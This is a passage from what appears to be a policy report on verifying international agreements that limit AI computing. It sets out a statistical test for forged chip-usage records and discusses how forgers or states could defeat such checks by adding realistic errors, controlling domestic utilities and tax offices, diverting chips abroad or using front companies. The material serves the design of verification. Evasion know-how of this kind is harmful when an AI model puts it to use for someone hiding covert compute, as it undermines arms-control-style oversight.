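score = sum over 12 months of (unexplained hours ÷ likely error)²

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, the score averages 12. A score above about 23 occurs in only 2.5% of honest years and suggests missing chips or undeclared work. A score below 4.4 is equally rare in honest years and should raise questions about where the numbers came from.

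A low score is easy to misread. If the verifier has estimated the errors at twice their true size, an honest site will average a score of 3 and its records will look forged. A verifier would be sensible to measure the normal scatter at sites it trusts before accusing anyone. The test also makes sense only for separately measured records, because an invoice that the billing system copied from the workload log should match it exactly.

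A forger who knows that a lack of random errors looks suspicious can add some. The errors must be the right size and appear in the right places. A faulty meter, for example, should be wrong in the same direction until someone repairs it. A skilled forger can do this, so natural-looking errors are much weaker evidence that records are genuine than a lack of errors is that they are fake.

### An evader with a state behind it

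A government that wants advanced AI can easily afford all of this, whether it spends $9 million a year on false power and revenue or $252 million to rent the declared computing. At home, it runs the tax office and may also own the utility, the banks and the telecom carriers. Records that would be independent evidence against a private company would then all come from the government under suspicion. Staff who might report a smuggler could face prison for reporting their government.

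A state has less of an advantage in faking records outside its own territory. If it diverts chips through Malaysia, it does not control the Malaysian utility or tax office, and the people it hires there risk prosecution. Decoy fleets make the most sense in such places, because chips already in a forbidden country do not need an approved address.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* objects more generally that a rational evader attacks whichever check is least likely to catch it, so a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part. This reasoning applies when the evader can choose among separate routes to a violation. A decoy operator has to satisfy several checks on the same fleet at once, so adding a meter makes its task harder even if the billing records are weak. But a state could avoid most of these checks, for example by serving its developers through a front company,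 and a better meter wouldn't help against that.

A state also needs real chips to do the work it declares, because dummy servers can't compute, however much it spends on them. If it wants more computing, this work reduces its gain. For example, if it diverts a whole fleet of 8,000 chips but declares them half busy, it must use the equivalent of 4,000 for the declared work and gains only the other 4,000. The state could declare less work, but that would attract more surprise tasks. It could also do the work on domestic chips, if it had any to spare.

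For a state, being caught may matter more than the cost of faking records. Parshall, writing about hidden computing, argues that the target for detection should depend on how the evader weighs risk against reward. A state that depends on imported chips has a lot to lose if exposure cuts off its supply. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert evaders, who want to avoid being caught, from overt ones, who are willing to break the rules openly. Evidence of tampering deters only covert evaders, so Petrie and Aarne propose countering overt ones with hardware that permanently disables a chip when someone tampers with it.

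A state may not need a decoy if it holds chips that were never on a register. Those chips have no declared site where an inspector would expect to find them, so their holder has no records to fake. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.
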